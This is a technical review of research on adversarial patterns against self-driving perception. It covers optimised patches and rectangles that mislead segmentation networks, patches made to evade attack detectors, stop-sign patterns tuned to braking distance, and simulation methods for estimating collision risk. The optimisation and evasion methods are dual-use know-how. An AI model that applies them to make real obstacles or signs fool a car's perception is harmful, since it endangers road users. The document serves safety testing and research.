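I₀ is the original pixel value, V is the share of the pixel that the rectangle covers, x is the paint colour, and C and b convert paint into what the camera records. If V is 0.5 and C is 0.8, paint that is one unit brighter makes the pixel 0.4 units brighter. If each unit of brightness in that pixel raises the loss by 0.02, the change in paint adds 0.008 to the loss. The gradient for colour is the sum of these contributions over all pixels and frames. For shape and placement, the program interpolates between images with slightly smaller and slightly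 larger values.

Seven quantities define each rectangle, three of them for colour, so five rectangles have 35. Yang and colleagues tested 40 scenarios and compared their method with Bayesian optimisation. They drove each scenario ten times with random traffic and pedestrians and added up CARLA's penalty points, which gave a score of zero without a pattern. The penalties include 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

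| Pattern | Bayesian optimisation | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 3.84 | 3.97 |
| One rectangle, free colour | 4.30 | 5.21 |
| Five rectangles, free colour | 4.70 | 7.43 |

Adding rectangles helped the gradient-based method most and hardly helped Bayesian optimisation. The two methods did about equally well with a single black rectangle, which has only four quantities to optimise.

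Comparing the top two rows comes close to testing the effect of colour. When the search used gradients, letting it choose any colour raised the penalty by 31%, although the average deviation from the normal path barely changed (0.98 and 1.00). All patterns came from searches in clear midday light, and the advantage of colour did not hold in all weather. The coloured rectangle scored lower than the black one under cloud (3.28 against 3.89) and in rain (3.33 against 3.87), but higher at sunset (3.28 against 2.60). Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that a search for an obstacle's colour should include several kinds of light.

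The approach also saved time. It needed 74 simulated drives and 1,000 rounds of calculation, about four hours per scenario.

| Method | Access to the network | Example | Cost per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Black-box | Two black lines, 4 quantities | 12,960 drives |
| Bayesian optimisation | Black-box | 1 to 5 rectangles, 4 to 35 quantities | 1,000 drives, over 22 hours |
| Gradients | White-box | The same rectangles | 74 drives, about 4 hours |

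Using gradients may not be worth the effort for a crate in a single colour, because six quantities are few enough for Bayesian optimisation, which needs no access to the network. A solid object is also harder to draw into recorded video than a flat rectangle, because the program would have to reproduce the shading on each side, the shadow and the changing view of the road behind it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which optimises patterns for vehicle bodies, notes that how well the renderer reproduces real scenes largely limits how strong an attack can be.

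### Making a pattern survive changes of view

The most thorough published searches for segmentation are for printed patches. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues optimised rectangular patches against networks fast enough for driving. They used white-box access to cause as many wrong labels as possible, whatever the wrong class.

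If a program optimises a patch for one fixed place in the image, the result may depend on an exact alignment of pixels that a moving camera never reproduces. Expectation over transformation avoids this by optimising the average loss over many random views:

δ* = argmax E[L(f(x̃), y)]

δ is the patch, x̃ is a street image with a randomly altered copy of the patch in it, f is the network and y holds the correct labels. E is the average over images and alterations. Suppose patch A causes errors in 90% of the pixels at one exact size and in none at four other sizes, while patch B causes errors in 50% at all five. Patch A wins at its best size, but its average is only 18%, so the method chooses B. In their tests on Cityscapes photographs, Nesti and colleagues varied the patch's size between 80% and 120%, shifted it by up to half its width and height, and added noise.

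Nesti and colleagues also changed the loss. The usual loss adds up the errors of all pixels, and the largest errors come from pixels that the network already mislabels, so much of the optimization only makes wrong labels more wrong. They split the pixels outside the patch into correctly and wrongly labelled groups, scaled the gradients from the two groups to the same length, and combined them with weights γ and 1 − γ respectively. They set γ to the share of pixels that still had the correct label, so the search starts by creating new errors and later strengthens them. With expectation over transformation, this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while the usual loss was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

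The scene-specific attack targets one billboard on one street, chosen in advance by the attacker. It projects the patch into each training image exactly as the camera would see it on that billboard, rather than placing it at random. CARLA supplies the positions and orientations of the billboard and the camera needed for this projection. Outside a simulator, an attacker would need photographs from many viewpoints, the camera's position for each, and a digital model of the street.

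### From photographs to a printed billboard

Nesti and colleagues tested the patches under increasingly realistic conditions. They pasted them into photographs from Cityscapes. They also put them on 3.75 × 7.5 m virtual billboards at three places in the CARLA simulator, which rendered the images. The table shows how many points lower the mean IoU (on a scale of 0 to 100) was with the patches than with a random pattern, averaged over the three networks in both tests.

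| Patch | Photographs, patch covers 2% | Photographs, patch covers 9% | CARLA billboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for one fixed place | 19 | 46 | 0.4 |
| Expectation over transformation | 13 | 26 | 5 |
| Scene-specific | not tested | not tested | 6 |

The patch that did the most damage in photographs had almost no effect when the simulator displayed it on a billboard. Tests on edited photographs alone may therefore be a poor guide to how physical objects perform. Exact geometry added just one point on average, although BiSeNet lost 13 points at one of the three places. Nesti and colleagues tested PSPNet only on photographs, where even the smallest patch lowered its mean IoU from 0.76 to 0.42, the largest drop of the four networks. This is evidence against the idea that PSPNet resists compact patches, although it did resist Mirsky's patches, which had a narrower aim.

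For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues recorded 1,000 images with a dashboard camera and used them to optimise a patch against ICNet, one of the three fast networks, with expectation over transformation. They printed the patch as a 1 × 2 m poster. The poster changed the labels of a sizeable area around it, whereas a printed random pattern did not. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect weakened with distance. The team concludes that the attacks are notably less effective in the real world and questions their practical relevance.

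In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) copied each frame from the drive towards the poster, covered the poster with white pixels in the copy, and counted how many labels outside the poster differed between the two versions. In the earlier frames, taken from farther away, fewer than 15% of these labels differed.

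The outdoor result is weak evidence that such attacks are harmless. The poster was only about a fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards, the researchers tested one network, and they could not control the weather. They did not try the scene-specific attack outdoors, and the network did not control the car.

Rossolini and colleagues also tested two billboards of the same size at once in CARLA. On average, the scene-specific patches lowered segmentation performance by about 7 points, but those made with expectation over transformation lowered it by only 1, so exact geometry mattered more with two patches.

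Their targeted attacks are closer to the problem of a missed obstacle. They tried to make the networks label all pedestrians as their nearest surroundings. When they optimised a pair of patches separately for each photograph, the average IoU for pedestrians fell from 0.48–0.65 to 0.19–0.30, depending on the network. Universal patches, which have to work on every photograph, were much less effective. DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians only fell from 0.89 to 0.88, and the largest drop was from 0.85 to 0.70. Relabelling road as pavement was far easier, at least in DDRNet, where universal patches lowered the IoU for road from 0.98 to 0.12. That error removes drivable area, so it seems more likely to make a car stop or swerve than miss an obstacle.

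An attacker may also want to avoid detection by the car's software. Effective patches tend to produce unusually high values inside the network, and Rossolini and colleagues used these values to recognise attacked images. When they penalised such values during the search for patches, the resulting patches were hard to detect but did little more damage than random ones. On the drive towards the printed poster, the detector flagged only close-up frames, where the patch also had its strongest effect.

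### Does a pattern work on other networks?

A white-box search is of limited use to an attacker who does not know which network a car runs, unless its results transfer to other networks. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* tested this on seven segmentation networks. The researchers optimised one patch against each network and pasted each patch into the centre of Cityscapes photographs, where it covered about 2% of the image. The table shows the loss in mean IoU, in points, compared with a random patch.

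| Network | Own patch | Most harmful patch from another network |
|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-M | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| ICNet | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 38.5 | 0 |
| SegFormer | 36.3 | 0.2 |

The patches did not transfer even among the three PIDNets, which share a design and differ mainly in size. The patch made for SegFormer, a vision transformer, changed labels far from it in the image. In the convolutional networks, most errors stayed near the patch, as they did around Nesti and colleagues' poster.

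The study describes its attack as black-box, but making each patch required the gradients of the network it was designed for. The study also used a limited form of expectation over transformation. The researchers scaled, cropped and flipped the street images, then pasted in the patch at a fixed size, facing the camera. The patches worked on new photographs of other streets, but the study did not test whether they would still work from a different viewpoint.

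Some attacks transfer better. Mirsky's remote patches kept some of their effect on other segmentation networks, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* optimises one pattern against several detectors at once to improve transfer. Shuvo and Hossain chose their road pictures using one detector, YOLOv2, and tested them in CARLA on four others. At some distance between 6 and 9 m, each of the four detected a false vehicle in every frame. This is probably because the picture resembles a vehicle when seen from the right spot, so it doesn't depend on a weakness specific to one network.

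The same reasoning could apply to a plain crate that matches the road. Low contrast removes information from the image, which would make segmentation harder for any network. An unusual colour that one network happens to associate with road might transfer to other networks as badly as an optimised patch. Researchers could tell these cases apart by searching for the worst colour and position against one segmentation network and then showing the same crates to several others.

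## How do simulated safety tests estimate the risk?

A search for harmful obstacles can prove that a car is able to fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary drives. A simulated safety test estimates this by combining two probabilities for each situation that the car may meet:

risk = Σ P(situation) · P(failure | situation)

Simulated safety tests estimate risk from how common a situation is and how often the car fails in it. Testers can count every missed obstacle as a failure or only collisions, so the same simulated drives can give two different risk estimates.

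To find the second probability, testers either run the car's real perception network on rendered images or replace it with a perception error model, which statistically generates missed detections and distance errors without processing images. Most of the studies in this section vary the positions and movements of ordinary vehicles and pedestrians, two change plain colours, and none tests optimised patches.

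### Rendered images and perception error models

In a closed-loop test with rendered images, the real network processes the pixels of a grey box, so the box's colour can affect the result without the tester having to specify how.

A simulated test cannot reveal a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out. If the virtual paint is perfectly matt, the test will not show what happens when glossy paint reflects the sky. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) acknowledge in *RADIUM* that their method cannot predict failures from causes the simulator leaves out, such as loose cables or lost data packets.

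A perception error model predicts a detector's mistakes from the true state of the scene. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the output of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with lidar. Given the vehicles present, the network predicts whether BEVFusion would detect each one and how far off the detected position would be. Because the model needs no images, a tester can run it with little computation and change the miss rate directly to find out how good perception has to be.

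An error model cannot show the effect of a factor that is missing from its inputs. If it receives only an object's size and distance, it will give a grey box and a white box the same chance of a miss when both are the same size and equally far away. It can also misjudge how often misses occur in consecutive frames. Suppose a network misses a grey box in 60% of frames. A model that treats each frame as independent would miss the box in ten successive frames with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real network might miss ten in a row far more often, because the box's colour stays the same from one frame to the next.

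### An error model with colour as an input

In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) simulated what they call colour-based detection failure. The tester chooses a colour that the automated system cannot interpret, and the closer another vehicle's colour is to this "blind" colour, the more likely the system is to miss the vehicle.

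The simulation shows simple shapes on a flat map from above and contains no real perception network. It adds any fog or darkness, averages the colour of the vehicle's pixels and calculates the distance between that average and the blind colour:

d = √((2 + r̄/256)·ΔR² + 4·ΔG² + (2 + (255 − r̄)/256)·ΔB²)

ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the differences in red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, and r̄ is the mean of the two red values. The weights roughly correct for how bright each colour looks to people. The largest possible distance, between black and white, is about 765. The software divides d by this maximum to set how strongly the colour affects detection. The table shows the formula applied to four invented vehicles, with a medium grey (100, 100, 100) as the blind colour.

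| Vehicle | Red, green, blue | Distance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grey | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Slightly lighter grey | 110, 110, 110 | 30 | 4% |
| Brown | 150, 100, 60 | 101 | 13% |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 465 | 61% |

If the share itself were the probability of detection, the system would always miss the matching grey vehicle and miss the white one 39% of the time. A working detector is unlikely to miss white vehicles that often. The rule is an assumption that Fuchs and colleagues did not fit to any network's errors.

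Under this rule, simulated fog can make a car easier to detect, although real fog would lower the car's contrast with the road. The simulation blends each pixel with a light grey (191, 191, 191), more strongly with distance. Suppose the blind colour is a red (200, 30, 30), so the system cannot detect a car of exactly this colour in clear air. Where fog replaces half of the colour, the car's average becomes about (196, 111, 111), which is 26% of the maximum distance from the blind colour.

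This happens because the rule compares the vehicle with a preset colour, not with the background. The rule acts like a network that has learned to associate a colour with the wrong class. To represent low contrast, the software would need to compare the obstacle with what is behind it in each frame.

Fuchs and colleagues used the simulation to train a program that hands control to either a human driver or the automated system. In the colour tests, the trained program avoided every collision that one of the two drivers could have avoided. A program that chose between them at random had up to 26 such collisions, depending on the junction and on how often it chose. These counts do not measure the risk from colour, because Fuchs and colleagues chose in advance some blind colours that would lead to a crash and some that would not.

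### Small perception errors that make a planner fail

Sadeghi and colleagues used perception errors to test two planners in five traffic scenarios. They first tuned the driving software until 100 random samples from their error model caused no collision in any scenario. They then searched for errors that would still cause one, while keeping the score for perception quality as high as possible:

1. The program hides one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive. If the ego vehicle hits it, the search continues with that vehicle.
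2. By repeated halving, the program looks for the shortest continuous gap in detection that still leads to a collision.
3. It replaces some of the misses with detections that have small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change if the quality score rises and the collision still happens.

In a left turn across traffic, the second step left 48 missed detections. After the third step, one missed detection combined with position errors averaging 6 cm was enough to cause harm. Most of the harmful error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on real scenes. The errors were few and small, but they occurred when the planner most depended on correct information.

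These sequences were also fairly likely under the error model, so it is surprising that none had appeared in the 100 random samples. One reason is the small number of samples. A failure with a probability of 3% per drive has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 drives.

The other reason is that a likely value can still belong to a very unlikely event. For a continuous quantity such as position error, the model gives a probability density, and the probability of a failure is that density multiplied by the width of the range that causes it. In an invented example, a range of position errors with a density of 2 per metre but a width of only 1 mm has a probability of 0.2%, while a range with a density of 0.1 per metre and a width of 0.5 m has a probability of 5%.

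Sadeghi and colleagues tested how wide a range of errors caused failures by adding random changes to the harmful errors. As these changes grew, the share of drives that still failed dropped quickly, while the quality scores stayed high for longer. The failures therefore seem to occupy small, isolated regions of the space of possible errors. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all such regions, so they could not show that it was low enough to be safe.

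The tests involved vehicles, and the program inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so the tests cannot show whether any paint or placement would make a camera produce those errors.

### Why the worst failure may add little risk

The most harmful obstacle may not be the one that adds most to the risk. The following figures are invented. A failure here means that the car fails to detect the box, whether or not the car then hits it.

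| Obstacle | Share of scenes that contain it | Share of those in which the car misses it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-grey box | 2% | 60% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Brown box | 30% | 10% | 3 percentage points |

A search for the worst obstacle would find the grey box, because the car misses it six times as often as the brown box. But the brown box adds two and a half times as much risk, so fixing that failure would prevent more misses on ordinary roads.

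An attacker changes this calculation by choosing what the car meets. If someone put out enough grey boxes to raise their share from 2% to 10% of scenes, grey boxes would contribute 6 percentage points of risk, more than the brown boxes. A car that drives towards one of these boxes has a 60% chance of failing to detect it, however rare grey boxes are elsewhere. The worst case is therefore a better guide to deliberate attacks than the likely failures, which remain the better guide to everyday driving.

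The example also shows how an error model that ignores colour can underestimate the risk. The car misses a box in 4.2% of scenes, and 32% of scenes contain one, so the model would learn a miss rate of about 13% for every box. Its estimate of the total risk would be correct at first. If the grey boxes then rose to 10% of scenes, the model would predict misses in 5.25% of scenes, but the true figure would be 9%.

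### How RADIUM finds and repairs failures

RADIUM, the method by Dawson and colleagues, looks for failures that are both harmful and reasonably likely, and then changes the driving policy to prevent them. The policy is the software that turns what the car senses into steering and acceleration. The method works as follows:

1. **Set a failure threshold.** Each simulated drive has a cost J(θ, φ). θ stands for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of its neural network, and φ for the conditions of the drive. A drive counts as a failure if its cost reaches a chosen threshold J*.

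2. **Define a sampling density.** The program draws conditions with a probability proportional to

   p₀(φ) · e^(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊)

Here p₀ measures how common the conditions are. In the simplest version, the bracket equals the gap between the cost and the threshold, or zero if the drive fails. Drives whose cost is far below the threshold therefore get little weight.

3. **Raise the pressure gradually.** The program multiplies the bracket by τ, which rises from 0 to almost 1. This is called tempering. At first the program samples ordinary conditions, and only later does it concentrate on failures. It is then less likely to settle on the first type of failure it finds. In the experiments, τ reached about 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.92 halfway through.

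4. **Use gradients to choose the next sample.** The program shifts the conditions a little in the direction that raises the density, and adds random noise. It then accepts or rejects the new conditions by a rule that keeps the samples in the right proportions. The noise helps it leave one type of failure and find another.

5. **Calculate the gradients through the images.** A change in another car's position alters the pixels, which alter the policy's commands and the rest of the drive. Dawson and colleagues wrote a simple differentiable renderer to follow this chain. The calculation is difficult where one object hides another, because a tiny movement can switch a pixel abruptly from one object to the other.

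6. **Repair the policy.** The program samples new policies, favouring those that stay close to the original and keep their costs below the threshold in the failures found so far. It then looks for failures of the new policies, since the old ones may no longer occur, and repeats the process.

Invented numbers show what the density in the second step does. Suppose the threshold is 10.

| Conditions | How common | Cost | Weight | Share of samples |
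|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2% | 12 | 0.020 | 15% |
| Near miss | 30% | 9 | 0.110 | 84% |
| Safe drive | 68% | 4 | 0.002 | 1% |

Failures make up 2% of ordinary drives but 15% of the samples. Most of the samples are still near misses, because these are common and lie close to the threshold. If the tester multiplied all costs and the threshold by ten, the near misses would almost disappear from the samples. The proportion of failures in the samples depends on the scale of the cost, so the samples alone do not give the risk. To estimate the risk, Dawson and colleagues drew 1,000 separate sets of conditions according to how common they were and counted the failures.

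RADIUM can also work without gradients. On the workstation used in the experiments, one simulated drive through a junction took 2.2 seconds without gradients and 6.7 seconds with them. In the tasks that used images, both versions produced policies with low failure rates, though the version with gradients did better on some tasks.

### What the hardware test showed

Dawson and colleagues tested the original and repaired policies for a highway task in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale car. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported rates.

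| Policy | 1,000 simulated trials | 20 hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% (3.2–5.9%) | 25% (9–49%) |
| Repaired | 0.6% (0.2–1.3%) | 5% (0.1–25%) |

The simulated improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The hardware percentages come from five failures before the repair and one after it. If the two policies were equally safe and all 40 trials were independent, six failures would split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. The hardware result agrees with the simulation but is weak evidence by itself that the repair made the car five times as safe.

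The evidence is stronger that the simulation underestimated how often the original policy would fail on the real car. If the true failure rate were 4.4%, only about one in 700 sets of 20 trials would have five or more failures. Simulation may therefore be better for comparing two policies than for predicting how often either will fail on the road.

These tests do not measure the effect of an obstacle's colour. In RADIUM's driving tasks, the conditions were the other vehicles' actions, described by 20 numbers on the highway and 30 at the junction. The policy on the small car used depth images, in which each pixel holds a measured distance, so an obstacle's colour would have had little or no effect on the images.

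### Colour as a further parameter

A tester could extend RADIUM to cover colour. In a hypothetical test, which Dawson and colleagues did not run, the tester would place a box on the road, add its colour and position to φ, and use a policy that drives from colour images. The cost could rise as the car comes closer to hitting the box.

To keep the calculation short, suppose that only the box's brightness c can change, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Boxes on real roads have an average brightness of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, following a normal distribution. The current box has a brightness of 0.5, and its cost is still below the failure threshold. Darker boxes are harder to detect, so the cost falls by 8 for each unit of added brightness. The gradient of the logarithm of the density is then

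(0.6 − 0.5)/0.2² − 8τ = 2.5 − 8τ

Early in the search, when τ is 0.1, the gradient is +1.7 and moves the search towards lighter, more common boxes. When τ is close to 1, the gradient is about −5.5 and moves the search towards darker, more harmful ones. With a step size of 0.01, this second gradient lowers the brightness by about 0.055 per step. The random noise is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the program still tries lighter boxes.

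The result would depend heavily on the assumed distribution of colours. To estimate the risk in ordinary driving, the tester would need to know how often boxes of each colour lie at each place on the road. To study deliberate attacks, the tester could instead give equal weight to every colour that paint can produce. The samples would then show what an attacker could achieve, but would no longer reflect normal traffic.

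The renderer's accuracy would also matter more, because a small error in shading or in the camera's response to paint could change the contrast between a grey box and the road.

### Perception-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many altered inputs. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) applies this method to Apollo 7.0, the driving system used in the TrashFuzz experiments. Its program, SimsV, renders each scene in the LGSVL simulator and compares the obstacles Apollo detects with those in the scene.

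SimsV changes a scene by adding, removing, moving or rotating an obstacle, swapping two obstacles, or changing the speed of one. It then keeps the new scene for further changes if it meets one of two goals:

- The scene activates parts of Apollo's perception networks that the previous scene did not. This goal aims at variety.
- Apollo misses more obstacles than before. This goal aims directly at perception failures.

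Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 five-second rounds. With the first goal and both camera and lidar, the median round had a recall of 0.6, meaning Apollo detected about 60% of the obstacles in an average frame. In the median round, it detected a vehicle in 80% of frames but a pedestrian in only 30%. Apollo performed worst with the camera alone.

These figures come from scenes that the program selected for being unusual, so they do not measure how often Apollo misses pedestrians in normal traffic. The two goals also led to different scenes. Activating new parts of the networks did not make Apollo miss more obstacles, so measuring activation is a poor substitute for measuring misses directly.

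Pham and colleagues then selected promising rounds, continued them for up to 45 seconds and found 11 with harmful or unwanted outcomes, including eight collisions. In one, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. In another, it detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash. It detected the pedestrian steadily for the last half second, too late to stop. An error model that matched only the average miss rate might not reproduce this sequence.

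Pham and colleagues chose which rounds to continue, so 11 out of 1,200 is not a collision rate. The program also has no operation that changes an obstacle's colour. A tester could add one, but Apollo's lidar would still detect many objects that matched the road in the camera image.

### Reachability-based failure search

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure to calculate every starting state from which a vehicle will end up somewhere unsafe, such as off the runway or inside a wall. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, combined it with rendered images to test an aircraft taxiing on a runway and a wheeled robot moving through an office. They did not test a road car, but two of their findings concern plain colours.

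The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. Chakraborty and Bansal divided each of these into 101 values, which gives about a million states. They rendered one image for each state and recorded how the aircraft's controller would steer. In a simplified form with separate time steps, the calculation is

V(x) = min(l(x), V(x′))

l(x) is the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, and is negative once the aircraft has left it. x′ is the state that follows x. If V(x) is negative, the aircraft will eventually leave the runway. Suppose state A leads to B, and B leads to C, which is 1 m off the runway. V is then −1 for all three states, and the program needs only one image for each of them.

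Simulating a complete drive from every state would render similar images repeatedly. Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that this would take about 67.5 days, compared with 6.5 hours for their method. For the robot, whose state has five values, their method took 6.5 days. They estimated from only ten complete drives that simulating all of them would take about 11,000 days.

In daylight, the aircraft's network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the image with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied safely. At night, it also taxied safely from the same starting point, because the marking was too dark to confuse the network. Low contrast helped here because the marking was harmless, but it would be dangerous if it caused the network to miss a solid box on the road.

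In the second finding, the robot's network repeatedly planned a path into one wall but not into others. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured that wall in the image to match another, the network chose a path across the floor instead. This shows that a plain colour can determine whether a camera-based system treats a solid surface as free space. The finding comes from a single wall and an indoor robot, so it cannot show how common the effect is on roads.

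Reachability analysis can find rare failures like these more reliably than random tests. With random starting points, it took an average of 145 simulated drives to find the runway-marking failure once. But, as with grid search, each added quantity multiplies the computing time. Repeating the aircraft analysis for ten values each of red, green and blue would take 1,000 runs, or about nine months. The method also produces only a set of unsafe states. To calculate the risk, a tester would have to know how often the vehicle starts in each state.

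### Test platforms from 2025 and 2026

Recent simulation studies mostly look for failures or measure sensitivity, and do not estimate how common each condition is. Examples are the 2025 work on Bayesian optimisation for virtual validation and the 2026 sensitivity study by Vassilev and colleagues.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, describe a platform that could supply some of the missing frequencies. It combines recorded vehicle movements, near-collisions and crashes reconstructed from official reports, and links them to copies of real roads for the CARLA simulator. The collection lists 19 datasets from 59 sites in eight countries, and 12 of the datasets have been converted to a common format so far. In a check of 500 vehicles, the average errors were below 0.15 m in position and 0.3 m/s in speed. One case study tests automated cars on road design hazards.

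With such data, a tester could estimate how fast cars usually approach a particular bend and how much space they leave, then place a box there in CARLA. The common format records each vehicle's position, outline, heading, speed and acceleration. Its basic fields do not include colour, so the tester would need another source to estimate how often drivers meet grey or brown boxes.

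## When does a missed obstacle lead to a collision?

A car that cannot steer around an obstacle will hit it if the camera system detects the obstacle too late for the car to stop, or stops detecting it when braking should begin. The share of camera frames in which a network fails is therefore a poor measure of collision risk. Most of the evidence concerns optimised patterns on stop signs and clothing, specially shaped objects, or bad weather. None of the studies below counted collisions with an obstacle in a plain, deliberately chosen colour.

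### Stopping distance

A car's stopping distance d is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking, so it needs about 26 m to stop. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre crate at that distance is only 19 pixels tall.

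If the network first segments the crate at 20 m, the car has 12.5 m left when it starts to brake. It reaches the crate at about 8.7 m/s (√(15² − 2 · 6 · 12.5)). The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

| Distance at first detection | Speed at impact | Share of original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 26.25 m or more | 0 | 0% |
| 25 m | 3.9 m/s | 7% |
| 20 m | 8.7 m/s | 33% |
| 15 m | 11.6 m/s | 60% |
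| 10 m | 14.0 m/s | 87% |
| 7.5 m or less | 15 m/s | 100% |

At half the speed, the car would need only 8.4 m, so first detecting the crate at 20 m would be harmless.

The timing of a failure can matter more than its length. Suppose a car approaches a crate at 15 m/s and its camera takes 10 images per second, which would give 40 images over the last 60 m if the car never braked. The planner brakes at the last possible moment and has no memory of earlier images. If the network misses the crate from 60 m to 27 m, it fails in 22 of the 40 images (55%), but the car still stops in time. If the network misses the crate only from 27.5 m to 20 m, it fails in just 5 images (12.5%), but the car hits the crate at 8.7 m/s. A system that kept the crate in memory for half a second after losing it would avoid this collision.

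Many attacks work best at close range. The effect of Nesti and colleagues' printed billboard weakened with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for distance estimates. The team pasted optimised patches onto the car ahead in recorded videos and ran the camera network of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on the result. With the most harmful patches, the average error was 34 m when the car ahead was within 20 m, and about 8 m when it was farther away. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s should already be braking at 20 m, so the large errors would matter more in slow traffic, where cars follow each other closely.

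### Why altered stop signs did not make the car run them

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on object detectors would make a whole driving system break a traffic rule. They chose optimised patches that hide stop signs, and combined three attacks with four detectors in five pairings. Their method had four steps:

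1. They printed full-size stop signs with the patterns, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m.
2. They ran the detectors on the videos and calculated how often each one found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.
3. In the SVL driving simulator, they took the sign's true position and randomly dropped detections at the measured rates.
4. They passed the remaining detections to a tracker, which links detections from successive images, and then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard speed and steering controllers.

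The third step is a perception error model that takes distance as its input. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames when averaged over all distances, depending on the pairing. Even so, the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

This result is due to the tracker, which in every case had already registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to brake. One of the attacks on the detector YOLOv3 worked well at long range, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking the sign.

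The highest success rate, 71%, also overstates the pattern's effect. It was measured on YOLOv2, an older detector that did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. The published YOLOv2 rates for the unaltered sign, averaged over distance in the same way, give a miss rate of about 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

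Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways and called the result SysAdv. One change was to how often the software uses each sign size when optimising the pattern. Earlier attacks used every size in a range equally often, but a camera on a moving car records more frames of the sign at small sizes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide grows from 20 to 21 pixels while the car covers 1.8 m, but from 40 to 41 pixels in less than 0.5 m. At constant speed, the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², so SysAdv uses sizes in that proportion.

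The other change limits the optimisation to the distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car commits a violation. The nearest is the minimum braking distance, because a car closer than that is either already stopping or can no longer stop in time. The farthest is the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign.

The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line, with ten runs for each figure.

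| Detector and speed | Original attack | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% required an extra term that made the pattern smoother. Together, the two changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 72%, whereas either change alone raised it to only 20% or 28%. The average share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign rose much less, from 55% to 74%.

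The difference comes from the additional misses between 20 and 25 m, where YOLOv5 missed the sign in 12% of frames with the original pattern and 93% with the new one. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, a car captures about six frames over those 5 m. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all six rises from about 0.0003% to 66%. Six consecutive misses are enough for a tracker with Apollo's settings to delete an object.

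Whether the original attacks caused violations also depended on how hard the car could brake. In a test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues lowered the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from about 20 m to 36 m. The original attack on YOLOv5, which had caused no violations with the stronger braking, then caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

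A test with pedestrians is closer to the case of a solid obstacle. The pattern was on a T-shirt, and the original attack led to collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. Its collision rate was 7% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The redesigned pattern raised the overall average to 82%.

All these results come from simulated drives. Random dropping probably makes tracking too easy, because a real network may miss more times in a row. The study also tested object detectors, not segmentation networks.

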